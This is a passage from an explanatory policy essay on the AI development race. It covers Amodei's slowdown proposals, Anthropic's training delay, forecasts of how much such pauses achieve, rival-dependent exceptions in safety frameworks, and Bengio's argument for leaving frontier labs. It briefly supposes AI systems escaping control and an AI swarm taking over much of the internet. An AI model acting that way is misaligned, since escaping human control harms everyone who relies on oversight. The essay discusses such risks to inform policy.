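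Stopping might also let an authoritarian government build the most powerful AI. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Some critics, including Elliot Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think that even Amodei's plan to slow down concedes too much. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

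This is a serious argument, and it justifies a careful developer's work if the developer's risk is low and others would otherwise build worse systems. It is weaker if the "top" of the race is still unsafe, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to hurry toward superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, which is the fourth case in the table. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field. He also says the race to the top works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead.

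### How much a slowdown achieves

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that building AI carefully was no longer enough and that development also had to slow down. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

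In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In that model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Even so, the shorter of the delays Amodei hoped for was a year, more than a hundred times the model's estimate.

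Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. In the same group's forecasting model, keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these forecasts are very uncertain. The waiting period has a larger effect than the six-week pause because it applies again each time a company improves its models.

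Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in America alone can't make the risk very small. He would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This strategy, in the last row of the table, depends on whether they can resume before the lead is gone. His group has also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

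There are some signs that joint restraint is possible. Dave Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal. OpenAI had already said, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to slow AI development. A company could easily make such statements while continuing to race, but a developer that hears its rivals offer to slow down has less reason to treat q as 100%.

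### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules include exceptions for what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another company released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception.

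An exception like this makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's system, withholding them prevents little harm. The exception makes less sense for losing control of an AI, because each new system may add its own danger. Two systems that each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control have a 19% chance of at least one escape. A rule that a company must be safer than its rival also sets only a relative standard. If several companies followed it, each could lower its safeguards after the others did and still be slightly safer than the worst.

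Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework and adopted three new versions between late April and early July 2026. Revisions can make a policy stricter as well as looser, and a fast-moving field needs some of them. But a policy that a company can rewrite protects people less than a limit that somebody else enforces.

### Whether to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects the race arguments altogether. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he wrote that neither the United States nor China, nor any company, is prepared to build AI safely. He said he had once played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their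 own part of it as safe as possible.

Bengio grants that employees have real reasons to stay. They have information and resources that outsiders lack, and a company may become more dangerous if careful people leave. If a mass departure raised the risk from 20% to 25%, but a joint pause would cut it to 5%, leaving would lower the overall risk only if it raised the chance of a pause from zero to more than 25%. A departure could also help, for example, by slowing the company down or giving safer projects more researchers. Bengio's organization, LawZero, is trying to build AI that remains under human control, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

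He writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this would rule out LawZero's work too, since no one can guarantee that its AI will be safe. It makes more sense as an objection to companies choosing the level of risk for everyone else. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei, who proposed slowing the race while his company was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

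Amodei accepts part of this, and wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects that officials will have to make disputed judgments because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk. Until governments have that power, Anthropic's promise to stop if it loses confidence in safe AI depends on the judgment of people who have spent years building AI.
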